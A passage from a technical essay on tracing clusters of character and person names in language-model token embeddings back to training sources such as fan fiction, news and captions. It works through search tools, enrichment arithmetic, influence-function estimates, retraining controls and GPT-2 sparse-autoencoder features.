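A list of glitch tokens from one model should not be used to filter another model's tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins gave each model three examples of a string and its repetition, then asked it to repeat 85 glitch tokens. GPT-2 small repeated 21% of them and GPT-J 20%, but GPT-2 XL repeated 51%, so about half of the tokens that such a list would remove are ones GPT-2 XL can repeat. On ordinary words, GPT-2 small scored 82%, GPT-J 100% and GPT-2 XL 98%. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the centroid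 makes a token harder to repeat. These results fit that explanation, but three models that also differ in size and training are too few to establish it.

### Filters that delete the finding

McCormick's work on GPT-2 small shows how a reasonable filter can hide results. In *Patterns and Messages*, he lists the vocabulary tokens that most resemble vectors from inside the network. Many of these lists contained only very frequent or very rare tokens. He had learned from a notebook by Neel Nanda that GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against predicting each token, strongly positive for words like *the* and strongly negative for rare tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". When the total bias of a list passes a threshold, his program prints "(high bias)" instead of the tokens.

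McCormick doubts that all the hidden lists are meaningless. Some of the vectors may be noise or carry information unrelated to word meaning, but others presumably serve to match a comma or the word *the*, and the filter hides those too. He thinks the filter is probably wrong about one table. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. One list for the word *home*, containing *He*, *She*, *Most* and *More*, apparently only just got past the filter. Because the filter replaces entire lists, a reader can't tell whether a hidden list contained one informative token among nine generic ones.

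The same can happen with a cluster of names. In the example of two photographers whose surnames always follow the same caption, the neighbours might include the copyright sign, the word *Images* and a rare surname from the same agency. A stop list could remove the word, a filter for whole words would remove the sign, and a strict test for under-training might remove the rare surname. This would remove the best clues to the captions and leave two surnames with no visible connection.

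Labelling neighbours is safer than deleting them. Each entry in the list can show its centred cosine, $N_{10}$, CSLS score and repetition test result, so that readers can see why it might be generic. If a shorter list is necessary, the full list should appear beside it, with the filters and thresholds used to shorten it. Any comparison tokens need the same treatment, because tuning a filter on one surname until its neighbours look related will make that surname seem more unusual than others not filtered the same way.

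## How to trace a cluster to the training text

A cluster that passes the comparison with chance and the check for generic tokens still needs an explanation. A web page that mentions both names is only weak evidence of what caused the cluster, because most pairs of well-known names appear together on some page.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence for a source from weakest to strongest, according to how many other explanations it excludes.

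| Evidence | What it adds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens suggest a theme to the analyst | A hypothesis to test | People find themes even in the neighbours of random vectors |
| The names occur together on web pages | Text that links them exists | The model may never have trained on it |
| The names occur together in the model's own corpus | The model could have learned from this text | The count may be normal for names this common |
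| One source supplies most of the joint occurrences | A specific suspect | The source may supply only a small part of each name's contexts |
| Models trained with the source have the cluster, and models trained without it do not | The source and the cluster go together | The models differ in other ways |
| Removing or reweighting the source changes the cluster | The source is a cause | The removal also made the names rarer |

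Only removing or reweighting training text is an experiment, but comparing existing models can come fairly close. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B have the same tokenizer but were trained on different text, so the same tokens can be looked up in both. For example, a cluster in GPT-NeoX might seem to come from a website that is in its corpus but not in OLMo's. If OLMo has the cluster too, the website is not necessary for it. If OLMo lacks the cluster, the website may be the cause, but so may any other difference between the two models. Comparing more models trained with and without the website makes those other differences less likely to explain the result.

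### What the search tools can count

Outsiders can count words in a model's actual training corpus only if its developer has published it. *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), announces a family of models whose data, code, weights and checkpoints are public, and names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other fully open models. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) points out that open corpora are only a proxy for the training data of most leading models. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so nobody outside the company can count how often two names occur together in it. GPT-J's clusters are easier to trace because it was trained on the Pile, a public collection.

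The main search tool is infini-gram, whose index is a suffix array (*Infini-gram*, 2024). The array lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and the distance between them gives the count. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 halvings. A related tool, infini-gram mini, uses a compressed index of the raw characters.

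The table lists the main corpora in the documentation of the two tools, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*.

| Corpus | Documents | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 3.16 billion | infini-gram |
| Dolma v1.7 | 3.40 billion | infini-gram |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 billion | both |
| RedPajama | 0.93 billion | infini-gram |
| C4 | 0.36 billion | infini-gram |
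| The Pile | 0.21 billion | both |
| Seven Common Crawl web crawls, January to July 2025 | 18.5 billion in total | infini-gram mini |

Neither list includes Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The lists also change. The infini-gram *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced the end of the full Dolma v1.6 index nine days after v1.7 arrived, so any count should be published with the name of the index it came from.

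Infini-gram counts occurrences, so a story that mentions a name 200 times adds 200 to the count. Counting documents requires retrieving the matches and collecting their distinct document numbers. A search for two names with AND finds only places where they are at most 100 tokens apart, or 1,000 if the user raises the limit, so it misses characters who appear in different chapters. If either name has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the joint count from a random sample of documents. For common words, the estimate can be zero even when they occur together, and infini-gram gives *birds* and *oil* as an example.

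Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive and finds a string even inside a longer word, so a search for *Martin* also counts *Martinez*. It accepts only one string at a time, so it can count two names together only if they are part of the same phrase. Its Common Crawl indexes show what was on the web in 2025, too late to be evidence of what an older model was trained on.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents WIMBD, a set of programs for describing a whole corpus. Its outputs include document counts, the distribution of web domains, duplicates and the most common phrases, and it also has a search engine for the documents. The domain distribution is especially useful here, because you can't show that a source is over-represented without knowing how much of the corpus it makes up.

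OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of a model's reply that occur word for word in the training data, and keeps the few made up of the rarest tokens. It then retrieves up to ten snippets for each stretch and ranks the documents by relevance. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply. If a stretch occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace picks ten occurrences at random, so the number of documents it displays doesn't show how often the stretch occurs in the training data.

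In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. That line is also in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so many other pages probably contain it, and the match doesn't show that the model learned it from fan fiction. They warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the output. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and none of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. The matches were stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

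Exact matching also fails on altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, leaving only short fragments that many files share, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. Caption formats and form letters pose the same problem because the names and dates change from copy to copy. The best search term is a short piece of the format that stays the same.

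### Calculating enrichment

Suppose two names occur together in 900 documents, of which 810 are fan fiction, and that fan fiction makes up 1% of the documents in the corpus. The enrichment is the source's share of the joint documents divided by its share of the corpus:

$$E = \frac{810/900}{0.01} = \frac{0.90}{0.01} = 90$$

If the joint documents were a random sample of the corpus, we would expect 9 of them to be fan fiction. The highest possible enrichment is 100, because fan fiction makes up 1% of the corpus and at most all of the joint documents can come from it. Comparing fan fiction with the rest of the corpus gives a ratio with no upper limit. Fan fiction contains 810 of the joint documents and the other 99% of the corpus contains 90, so a fan fiction document is about 891 times as likely as another document to contain both names.

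Chance cannot explain a difference between 810 and 9, but the result is less informative than it looks. Let $x$ be the share of each name's own documents that are fan fiction, and suppose the names are otherwise unrelated, so that within each part of the corpus they meet only by accident. The expected number of joint documents in each part is proportional to the product of the two names' counts there, divided by the size of that part. The ratio of joint documents in fan fiction to those elsewhere is then

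$$\frac{x^2/0.01}{(1-x)^2/0.99}$$

The ratio is 810 to 90, or 9, when $x$ is only about 0.23. Two popular first names could therefore show a 90-fold enrichment even if fan fiction supplied under a quarter of the documents for each and no story had any special reason to use both. The calculation should also cover each name separately and pairs of similarly frequent names whose embeddings are not close. If those pairs are also about 90-fold enriched, fan fiction doesn't explain why this pair is close.

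The total number of documents containing each name also matters. If each name occurs in 1,000 documents, the 810 pieces of fan fiction supply most of what the model can learn about either name. If each occurs in 500,000, the fan fiction is only 0.16% of them and can hardly affect the names' vectors.

Copies can inflate the result too. If the 810 documents are copies of just 40 stories and the other 90 documents are all different, fan fiction supplies 40 of 130 distinct documents, and the enrichment falls to 31, assuming its share of the corpus stays at 1%. Both figures are useful, because the model trained on all the copies, but only the distinct stories are independent evidence that fan fiction in general links the names.

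The share of the corpus must also be measured in tokens rather than documents, because stories are long and longer documents are more likely to contain any two names. Fan fiction might be 1% of documents but 5% of tokens, in which case the enrichment by tokens would be 18. Whoever labels the documents should use the web address or some other feature that doesn't involve the names, since a classifier that recognises fan fiction by its characters would produce the enrichment by itself.

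Small counts need more caution, especially if the analyst did not choose the source in advance. Ai2 sorts Dolma 3 into 576 categories. If only four documents contain both names and two of them fall into the same category of average size, that category is enriched 288-fold. If all categories were the same size, this would happen by chance for about one in a hundred such pairs of names. It would happen more often if the sizes were unequal.

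### Comparing contexts as well as documents

Training text can cause two names to cluster even if they never appear in the same document. In the example of two photographers, each caption credits only one of them, so their surnames may never share a document. Suppose one surname occurs in 1,000 documents, 700 of them from the picture agency, and the other occurs in 800, 600 of them from the agency. If the agency supplies 0.1% of the corpus, the surnames are 700 and 750 times as common there as in the corpus overall, even if no document contains both.

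Words can also appear together often without having similar vectors. Nearly every text that contains *Sherlock* also contains *Holmes*, but *Sherlock* comes first and the two fit different places in a sentence, so the number of texts that contain both is a poor guide to how close their vectors should be.

A cluster can be traced by comparing the names' context profiles, which are tables of the words that occur around each name. A practical way to build a profile is to sample 1,000 random occurrences of the name and count the five tokens before and after each one. Converting the counts to pointwise mutual information (PMI) keeps common words from dominating, and the cosine between two profiles then measures their similarity. Repeating the calculation for control names of similar frequency shows whether the result is unusual. For an unembedding matrix, the text before the name matters more,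 because the model predicts the name from it. For a separate input matrix, the text after the name matters more, because the model uses the name to predict what follows.

Infini-gram can return the distribution of tokens that follow a phrase, based on at most 1,000 occurrences. This covers the half of the profile that comes after a name, but the half before it requires retrieving documents. If the profiles match, the next step is to remove the suspected source from both samples and compare them again. If the photographers' profiles no longer match without the agency's captions, retraining the model without those captions would test whether they caused the names to cluster.

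### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Measuring how an association between words changes when documents are removed from the training text gives stronger evidence. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) developed a way to estimate this change for any document, then checked the estimates by removing documents and retraining. They used GloVe, which learns its vectors from a table of co-occurrence counts, and two corpora: 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia (17 million tokens) and 1.4 million articles from *The New York Times* (976 million tokens).

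Their main measure compares science words, $S$, and arts words, $T$, by how much closer each is to male words, $A$, than to female words, $B$. For a word $c$, the difference is

$$g(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(c,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(c,b)$$

and the effect size is

$$\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S} g(s) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T} g(t)}{\operatorname*{std}_{c\in S\cup T} g(c)}$$

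A positive value means that science words are closer to male words than arts words are. The effect size was 1.14 in the newspaper corpus, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across training runs that differed only in random seed. A second measure, used as a harmless alternative, compared musical instruments and weapons by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words.

GloVe makes deletion easy to describe. If $X_{ij}$ is the weighted count of word $j$ near word $i$, the table for the whole corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, and removing document $k$ gives $\tilde X = X - X^{(k)}$. The training objective is

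$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i\cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $w_i$ and $u_j$ are the word and context vectors, $b_i$ and $c_j$ are adjustable constants, and $f$ gives more weight to frequent pairs.

The standard tool for this kind of estimate is an influence function, which approximates how the best parameters would shift if the training data changed slightly. It requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, and for the newspaper model that matrix would have about 86 million rows. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating the context vectors and the constants as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row of counts, and the estimate is

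$$\tilde w_i \approx w_i - H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla_{w_i}J(\tilde X) - \nabla_{w_i}J(X)\big], \qquad H_i = \sum_j 2f(X_{ij})\,u_j u_j^{\top}$$

The bracket measures how the missing counts change the pull on the vector, and $H_i$ measures how strongly the remaining counts hold it in place. In the newspaper model, $H_i$ has only 200 rows, and the calculation covers only test words that occur in the document.

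Random variation between training runs would hide the effect of removing a single document, so the researchers removed 40 sets of 10 to 10,000 documents that were predicted to have large effects, and retrained five times without each set. The squared correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and measure. Removing the targeted sets changed the effect size significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Removing 1,000 newspaper articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. The estimates were too small for the largest changes but ranked the sets correctly.

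Brunet and colleagues found that simple counting was much worse than their own method at identifying the Wikipedia articles that most affected an association. They first ranked the articles by how much each one changed the association in a table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero. Removing the top 10 articles on that ranking reduced the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the top 10 by their own estimate. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms alongside male or female words, so a search for documents that contain two given names would miss articles like these.

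The rarer a word was, the more its position changed when documents were deleted, which suggests that rare surnames are particularly sensitive to a few documents. The documents that were influential in GloVe were mostly influential in word2vec too. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe, under 1% of the corpus, reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11.

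The same method could trace a cluster in a GloVe model. One would replace the science and arts measure with the average cosine between the cluster's members minus their average cosine with control names, then rank documents by how much removing each one should lower that difference.

### Doing the same for a language model

Tracing a cluster is harder in a large language model than in GloVe because the model has no table of counts from which to subtract a document. Each document updates every layer, and its effect depends on what the model has already learned, so a name's row in the embedding matrix depends partly on text that never mentions the name. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions too computationally demanding for trillions of training tokens, so OLMoTrace searches for matching text instead.

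Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty have since applied influence functions to a sample of Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3 (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace*, 2026). They sampled 5.68 million of its 1.26 billion documents across all 576 categories, and estimated how much each category influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. Literature was the category most closely tied to a test of social reasoning. When they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents.

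That study concerns benchmark answers, not token embeddings, and its method would need changes to explain a cluster of names. The sample covers 0.45% of the corpus, so a name that occurs in 1,000 documents would appear in about four or five sampled documents, too few to identify a source. The sample would have to include every document that mentions the names. Unlearning also changes a finished model, which isn't the same as training one without the documents.

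Brunet and colleagues' shortcut has a possible counterpart for the unembedding matrix. If we freeze the rest of the network, the final states $h$ no longer change, and we can estimate how one token's vector $e_v$ would move without certain documents. The matrix of second derivatives for that vector is

$$H_v = \sum_{\tau} p_v^{(\tau)}\big(1-p_v^{(\tau)}\big)\,h^{(\tau)}h^{(\tau)\top}$$

where $\tau$ runs over the predictions in training. It has only 4,096 rows in a model with that many dimensions. However, the frozen states themselves depend partly on the documents in question, and real training stops before the vectors settle. The estimates would be useful only if they agreed with retraining, as they did for GloVe.

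The most direct test is to train small models with and without the source, using several random seeds for each. Deleting the source also makes the names rarer, so the test needs a control in which the names are equally rare. Suppose the source is captions, and each name occurs 10,000 times, 8,000 of them in captions. Deleting the captions leaves 2,000 occurrences. The control deletes a random 80% of all occurrences, which also leaves 2,000, but about 1,600 of those are still in captions. If the names stay close in the control but separate when the captions are deleted, the captions rather than the names' rarity explain the cluster. Training more models with half or twice as many captions would show whether the similarity rises with the amount of text from the source.

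### When the tokenizer learned from other text

Developers may build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, as they did for OLMo v1.7. In that case, finding where a name appears in the tokenizer's text explains why the name has its own token, but not why its vector lies where it does.

A search tool may use a different tokenizer from the model's. Most of infini-gram's indexes use Llama 2's, and a query finds only matches that start and end at that tokenizer's token boundaries. A name that is one token in GPT-2 may be several in Llama 2, and searching for it with and without a leading space may find different places in the text. Infini-gram indexes one sample of Dolma with two tokenizers, and the same documents come to 8.0 billion tokens with OLMo's and 9.2 billion with Llama 2's. The safest check is to run the model's own tokenizer over a sample of its training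 text and count how often the exact token ID occurs. If it hardly ever occurs, the token is under-trained, and there is no need to keep searching for shared contexts.

### Copies, lists and code

Two names can have a high joint count even if nobody wrote about them together. Alphabetical lists of surnames, spelling dictionaries and staff directories put thousands of names in one document. A list of 5,000 names contains about 12.5 million pairs, nearly all of them meaningless. Code repositories also contain such lists, for example to fill test databases with invented customers, and programmers copy them between projects. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in OLMo's pretraining data.

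These documents can still affect the embeddings. In a list, any surname can follow any other, so a model trained on many copies may learn that all of them fit the same contexts. But this would draw the whole list together, so if only two of its names are close, the cause is probably elsewhere. Giving documents less weight the more names they contain will make other sources easier to see. Reading 50 random matches before calculating anything usually shows whether lists are a problem.

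### Why a model's output doesn't prove membership

When a corpus isn't public, people often test the model instead. If it can continue a passage word for word, they conclude that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) checked this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could produce exactly when given the first. They then removed every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

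A search of the corpus for the sources of a random sample of these sequences found near-duplicates in every case. A stricter filter then removed every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any one of them, and a new model trained on the remaining text could complete only about 1% of the sequences. The ones it completed were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

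The researchers also trained existing models to produce a text from examples that shared no long run of tokens with it. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens in each example with random ones, choosing different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case, which changes almost all the tokens, also often worked. The slides for the paper (Liu, 2025, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*) still describe a completed sequence as strong evidence that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. But completing the text doesn't prove that an exact copy was there.

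A model's statements about two names are weaker evidence of what was in its training text than a long exact completion. In Willison's test, Olmo 3 generated false claims that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. A model's claim that two people in a cluster worked together is only a lead to check in the corpus.

The deletion result also affects retraining experiments. If two names stay close after researchers delete all exact copies of a page and retrain the model, near-duplicates may be responsible. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a filter that also removes partial matches before concluding that the page has no effect.

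## Clusters of names from fiction, fan fiction and news

The same character can appear in a novel, in newspaper articles about it and in fan fiction, which fans write about existing characters. If the training text determines a name's neighbours, they should differ between these sources. Researchers have trained small models on some of the sources separately and found that the neighbours do differ. There is much less evidence for large language models, which learn from all the sources at once.

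### One method on several corpora

Rowe, Henderson and Wang (2021), in *Text mining, Hermione Granger, and fan fiction*, used word2vec to compare J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels with 450 pieces of fan fiction based on them. In the novels, the names used most like *Hermione* were those of her friends *Harry* and *Ron*. In the fan fiction, they were the names of other girls and women. Rowe and colleagues take this as a sign that these fans share a reading of the character that differs from Rowling's.

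A simpler reason may be that the novels mostly don't mention other girls often enough for Word2vec to place *Hermione* near them. In *Capturing Differences in Character Representations Between Communities*, Kang (2024) counted character names in the novels, in a Harry Potter forum on Reddit and in stories from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan fiction site. The forum posts and stories cover one year from January 2020.

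| Corpus | Size | Female characters among the ten most mentioned | Draco Malfoy's rank by mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 7 books | 1 | 9 |
| Reddit forum | 48,952 posts and 661,602 comments | 2 | 8 |
| AO3 | 35,836 stories | 3 | 2 |

Kang then trained a separate word2vec model on each corpus with the same settings. Vectors from separate models are not directly comparable, because each model can end up with its whole space rotated differently. A Procrustes transformation solves this by finding the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the vectors of the same words in two models, the usual version finds

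$$R^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \|AR - B\|$$

After the rotation, the cosine between a name's two vectors shows how similarly the two corpora use it. Kang computed this cosine for 57 common character names, comparing each fan community with the novels. Neither community was consistently closer to the novels, and the size of the change depended on the character.

A second test compared the two fan communities without relying on the rotation. It builds an axis between two groups of words, such as words for kindness, $K$, and words for cruelty, $C$, and scores each name $n$ by its cosine with that axis:

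$$\text{score}(n) = \cos\Big(n,\ \operatorname*{mean}_{k\in K} k - \operatorname*{mean}_{c\in C} c\Big)$$

Kang ranked the names by this score in each model. *Draco* ranked 14 places closer to the kind end in the AO3 model than in the Reddit model, and 40 places closer to the beautiful end of a similar axis. This could have happened because the two communities use words like *beautiful* differently, so Kang also compared the words that define the axes across the aligned models. Their average cosine was 0.664 to 0.752, depending on the group, compared with 0.721 for stop words such as *the*, whose use should hardly differ. The axis words had therefore changed about as little as the stop words, so most of Draco's shift probably comes from the contexts in which his name appears.

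The 40 places are harder to interpret, because a small change in score can move a name past many others when scores are close. Kang trained one model per corpus, so the ranks also include some of the variation between runs that Antoniak and Mimno measured. Forum comments discuss characters, while stories describe what they do, so a name could move even if both groups of fans think the same of the character.

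Another of Kang's comparisons avoids that last problem by staying within AO3. Kang compared the words used to describe Draco in stories that pair him romantically with Harry and in stories that pair him with Hermione. On a weak-to-strong axis, the descriptions averaged −0.15 in the stories that pair him with Harry and −0.02 in those that pair him with Hermione. On a submissive-to-dominant axis, they averaged −0.18 and −0.06. Each gap is about one standard deviation, but Kang used only the descriptions most characteristic of each pairing, which makes the gaps larger than they would be with all descriptions. The test also measures the words around *Draco*, not the name's own vector. Still, it suggests that a name's contexts can differ between two groups of stories on the same site, so "fan fiction" may be too broad a label for the source of a cluster.

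In the ranking of evidence for a source, both studies come close to comparing models trained with and without it, because they apply one method to separate corpora. But they used small word-embedding models, not large language models, and trained each one on a single source.

### Mixing sources in one vector

A language model has only one row for *Harry* in its embedding matrix, and that row has to serve for the wizard, the prince and everyone else with the name. A simple calculation shows how much this can dilute a cluster. Suppose that a share $s_1$ of one name's contexts and a share $s_2$ of another's come from the same story, that the story pulls both vectors in one direction, and that their remaining contexts pull them in directions perpendicular to it and to each other. If each vector is the average of these pulls, then

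$$\cos = \frac{s_1 s_2}{\sqrt{\big(s_1^2+(1-s_1)^2\big)\big(s_2^2+(1-s_2)^2\big)}}$$

If 90% of each name's contexts come from the story, the cosine between the names is 0.99. At 50% it is 0.5, and at 10% it is 0.01. If the share is 90% for one name and 10% for the other, the cosine is 0.11. Real training doesn't average contexts in exact proportion, and because pointwise mutual information is logarithmic, a small share can count for more than it does in this calculation. But the calculation explains why invented or unusual names are easier to trace than ordinary ones. If *Harry* and *Ron* are close in a large model, the reason may be text about other men with those names.

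News coverage can also dominate what a model associates with an ordinary given name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord studied this in *"You are grounded!"* (2020), using language models of the time. Depending on their training text, models tended to continue *Donald* with *Trump*. Continuations of "Donald is a", which doesn't indicate which Donald is meant, differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative. Additional pretraining on different text seemed to reduce the problem.

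Changing the training text and observing the result is among the strongest kinds of evidence for a source. However, this experiment measured the models' output, which can change even if the token embeddings don't, because later layers also learn from the added text. It supports the idea that news about one person can determine how a model treats a given name, but it doesn't show which names became neighbours.

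### Character names in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has some striking lists of related character names. They come from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's vectors into a small number of reusable parts. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one for each layer on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. The autoencoder approximates a vector $x$ as

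$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions called features, and most of the weights $a_i$ are zero. The autoencoder for the model's input has 24,576 features. At that point, the vector $x$ is just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, before any context has had an effect. On average, about 12 features are active for each token, and together they account for 99% of the variation.

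Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists the tokens whose scores each feature raises most. A token's score is the dot product of the feature's direction with the token's unembedding vector. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the list for a feature that mainly represents one name is much like the list of that name's neighbours in the embedding matrix. The table leaves out other forms of the starting word and shows the version of each remaining token that has a leading space.

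| Main token | Its score | Next tokens, highest score first | Range of their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss | 3.40 | Yang, Pyrrha, Jaune, Ruby, Blake | 2.58 to 1.90 |
| Potter | 3.91 | Weasley, Malfoy, Rowling, Granger, Snape | 2.25 to 1.72 |
| Pony | 3.76 | Canter, Sparkle, unicorn, Pegasus, Celest | 2.12 to 1.38 |

All six names in the list for *Weiss* are characters in *RWBY*, an American animated web series. The cluster looks spurious because *Weiss* is also a German surname, *Yang* a Chinese one, *Jaune* the French for "yellow", and *Ruby* a gemstone and a programming language. The rest of the top ten are versions of the same names without a leading space. The list is far more consistent than the vague themes that Sam Marks saw in about a fifth of his lists from random vectors.

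Neuronpedia's list for *Pony* also includes pieces of names. *Canter* and *Celest* are the beginnings of Canterlot and Celestia, a city and a princess in the television series *My Little Pony*. Further down, with a score of 1.28, is *utters*, probably because it occurs in the name of another character, Fluttershy. It also occurs in many ordinary words, such as *shutters*, so a token's presence on the list doesn't mean that most of its uses come from the series.

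These scores are dot products, and converting them to cosine similarities requires the length of each token's vector. Each list also describes only one feature, while a typical token has about 12. The feature for *Weiss* might isolate the part of the vector that comes from *RWBY* and leave its use as a German surname to other features. The neighbours of the complete row could then be mostly other German surnames. Looking them up by centred cosine would take a few minutes and show whether they are. Neuronpedia reports that the feature is active on 0.039% of tokens, or about one in 2,600. The name Weiss is much rarer than that in web text, so the feature must respond to other tokens too.

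Anyone looking for names from popular series among the 24,576 features could also have found these three lists easily, so we can infer little from them about how common such clusters are. The lists aren't accompanied by a count of the names in any corpus or by a retraining experiment, which makes them the weakest kind of evidence in the ranking, where the tokens suggest a theme to the reader. There seems to be no published report that attributes a cluster like these to fan fiction and tests the claim by counting documents or retraining a model.

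The lists do contain some hints about the source. *Rowling* is third among the other names on Neuronpedia's list for *Potter*, ahead of *Granger* and *Snape*. She is the author, not a character, so her position suggests articles about the books more than stories set in their world, although many fan fiction writers name her in a disclaimer. The *RWBY* names *Yang*, *Blake* and *Ruby* all score slightly higher without a leading space than with one (2.63 against 2.58 for *Yang*). A name has no leading space when it begins a line, as speakers' names do in episode transcripts. The differences are small, and paragraphs of prose can also begin with a name, so this is only a reason to include transcripts in the search.

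### Adding novels to the training data

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested how fiction as a whole affects a language model by training two versions of BERT with the same settings and the same amount of text, 2 billion words. One used only Wikipedia. The other used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. They then hid words in passages that neither model was trained on and had each model predict the missing words.

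The model trained partly on novels got 66% of the hidden words right in new novels, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia model. On new Wikipedia articles, it got 63% right, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia model. It still predicted pronouns such as *you*, *she* and *him* better in those articles, but *michelle* and *ronnie* were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind.

One explanation is that novels change what a model learns about given names. A Wikipedia article uses *Michelle* for a real person, usually with a surname and facts that help to identify her. A novelist could have called the character almost anything, so the surrounding words are less help in predicting the name. But the second model also had 25% less Wikipedia text, which alone could make it worse at names that occur mainly there. To test this, a third model could be trained on only the 1.5 billion words of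 Wikipedia. If it predicted *michelle* as badly as the model with novels, the novels would not be the cause.

In the ranking of evidence, this study counts as a comparison of models trained with and without a source, and it is cleaner than a comparison of models from different developers. However, Roland and So measured predictions and did not compare token embeddings. Comparing the two models' input matrices could show whether given names are closer together after training on novels, and whether the names of a particular cast are closer than the rest.

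Thousands of unrelated novels have thousands of different casts, so they should mostly teach a model that given names are interchangeable. Fan fiction uses the same cast in story after story, which should link those names to the same places, objects and events. The seven Harry Potter novels total roughly a million words. Even if the AO3 stories in Kang's collection averaged only 2,000 words, they would total about 72 million, from one site in one year. If a model's corpus includes that site and only a few copies of the novels, fan fiction will supply most of the contexts for *Draco*.

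Each model's training corpus has to be checked for fan fiction. Roland and So cite an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. That figure covers books and excludes fan fiction on the web. *FicSim* (2025), a data set for measuring similarity between long stories, uses publicly available texts from AO3, which are labeled by their authors. If the crawler kept those labels, they could help to sort stories by series without a classifier that looks at character names.

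Conversations with chatbots may also add clusters of names to later training data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the requests for fiction in *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as fan fiction. This is probably an underestimate, because the classifier missed many examples. One user asked for a scene between Naoto and Kanji, a couple from the video game *Persona*, and specified their personalities and clothes. If a developer trains a model on such conversations, the names will occur together in that training data too, but the conversations are much too recent to have affected GPT-2.

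Memorisation tests give a different kind of evidence about fiction in the training data. A researcher hides a character's name in a short passage from a novel and asks the model to supply it. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) used this test on stories about people who create artificial humans and fall in love with them. It cites earlier work which found that GPT models had memorised mostly older classics and newer fantasy and science fiction. In its own tests, film scripts from the web mostly appeared to be memorised, but some works that were available online did not. It also suggests that fan fiction forums may have influenced the models' stories, but did not test this.

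As with long exact completions, a correct answer doesn't show which source the model learned the passage from, because reviews, study guides and fan discussions also quote popular books. It is also weak evidence about clusters, since a model can supply the right name in a sentence even if that name's embedding isn't near those of the other characters' names. Chatbots also overuse certain names in their own stories, such as those of the couple discussed on the website *Elias & Clara*, but this is evidence about their output rather than their embeddings.

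### Other reasons for the same neighbours

Even if the complete rows of *Weiss*, *Pyrrha* and *Jaune* turn out to be close in GPT-2, the source could also be transcripts of the series, reviews, episode summaries, forum discussions or fan-written encyclopedias. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text, so Wikipedia's article on the characters is an unlikely cause in that model, but it could matter in others. For Harry Potter, copies of the books are another possible source. Kang downloaded the novels from a public code repository, so a crawler could easily have collected them without drawing on an official collection of books.

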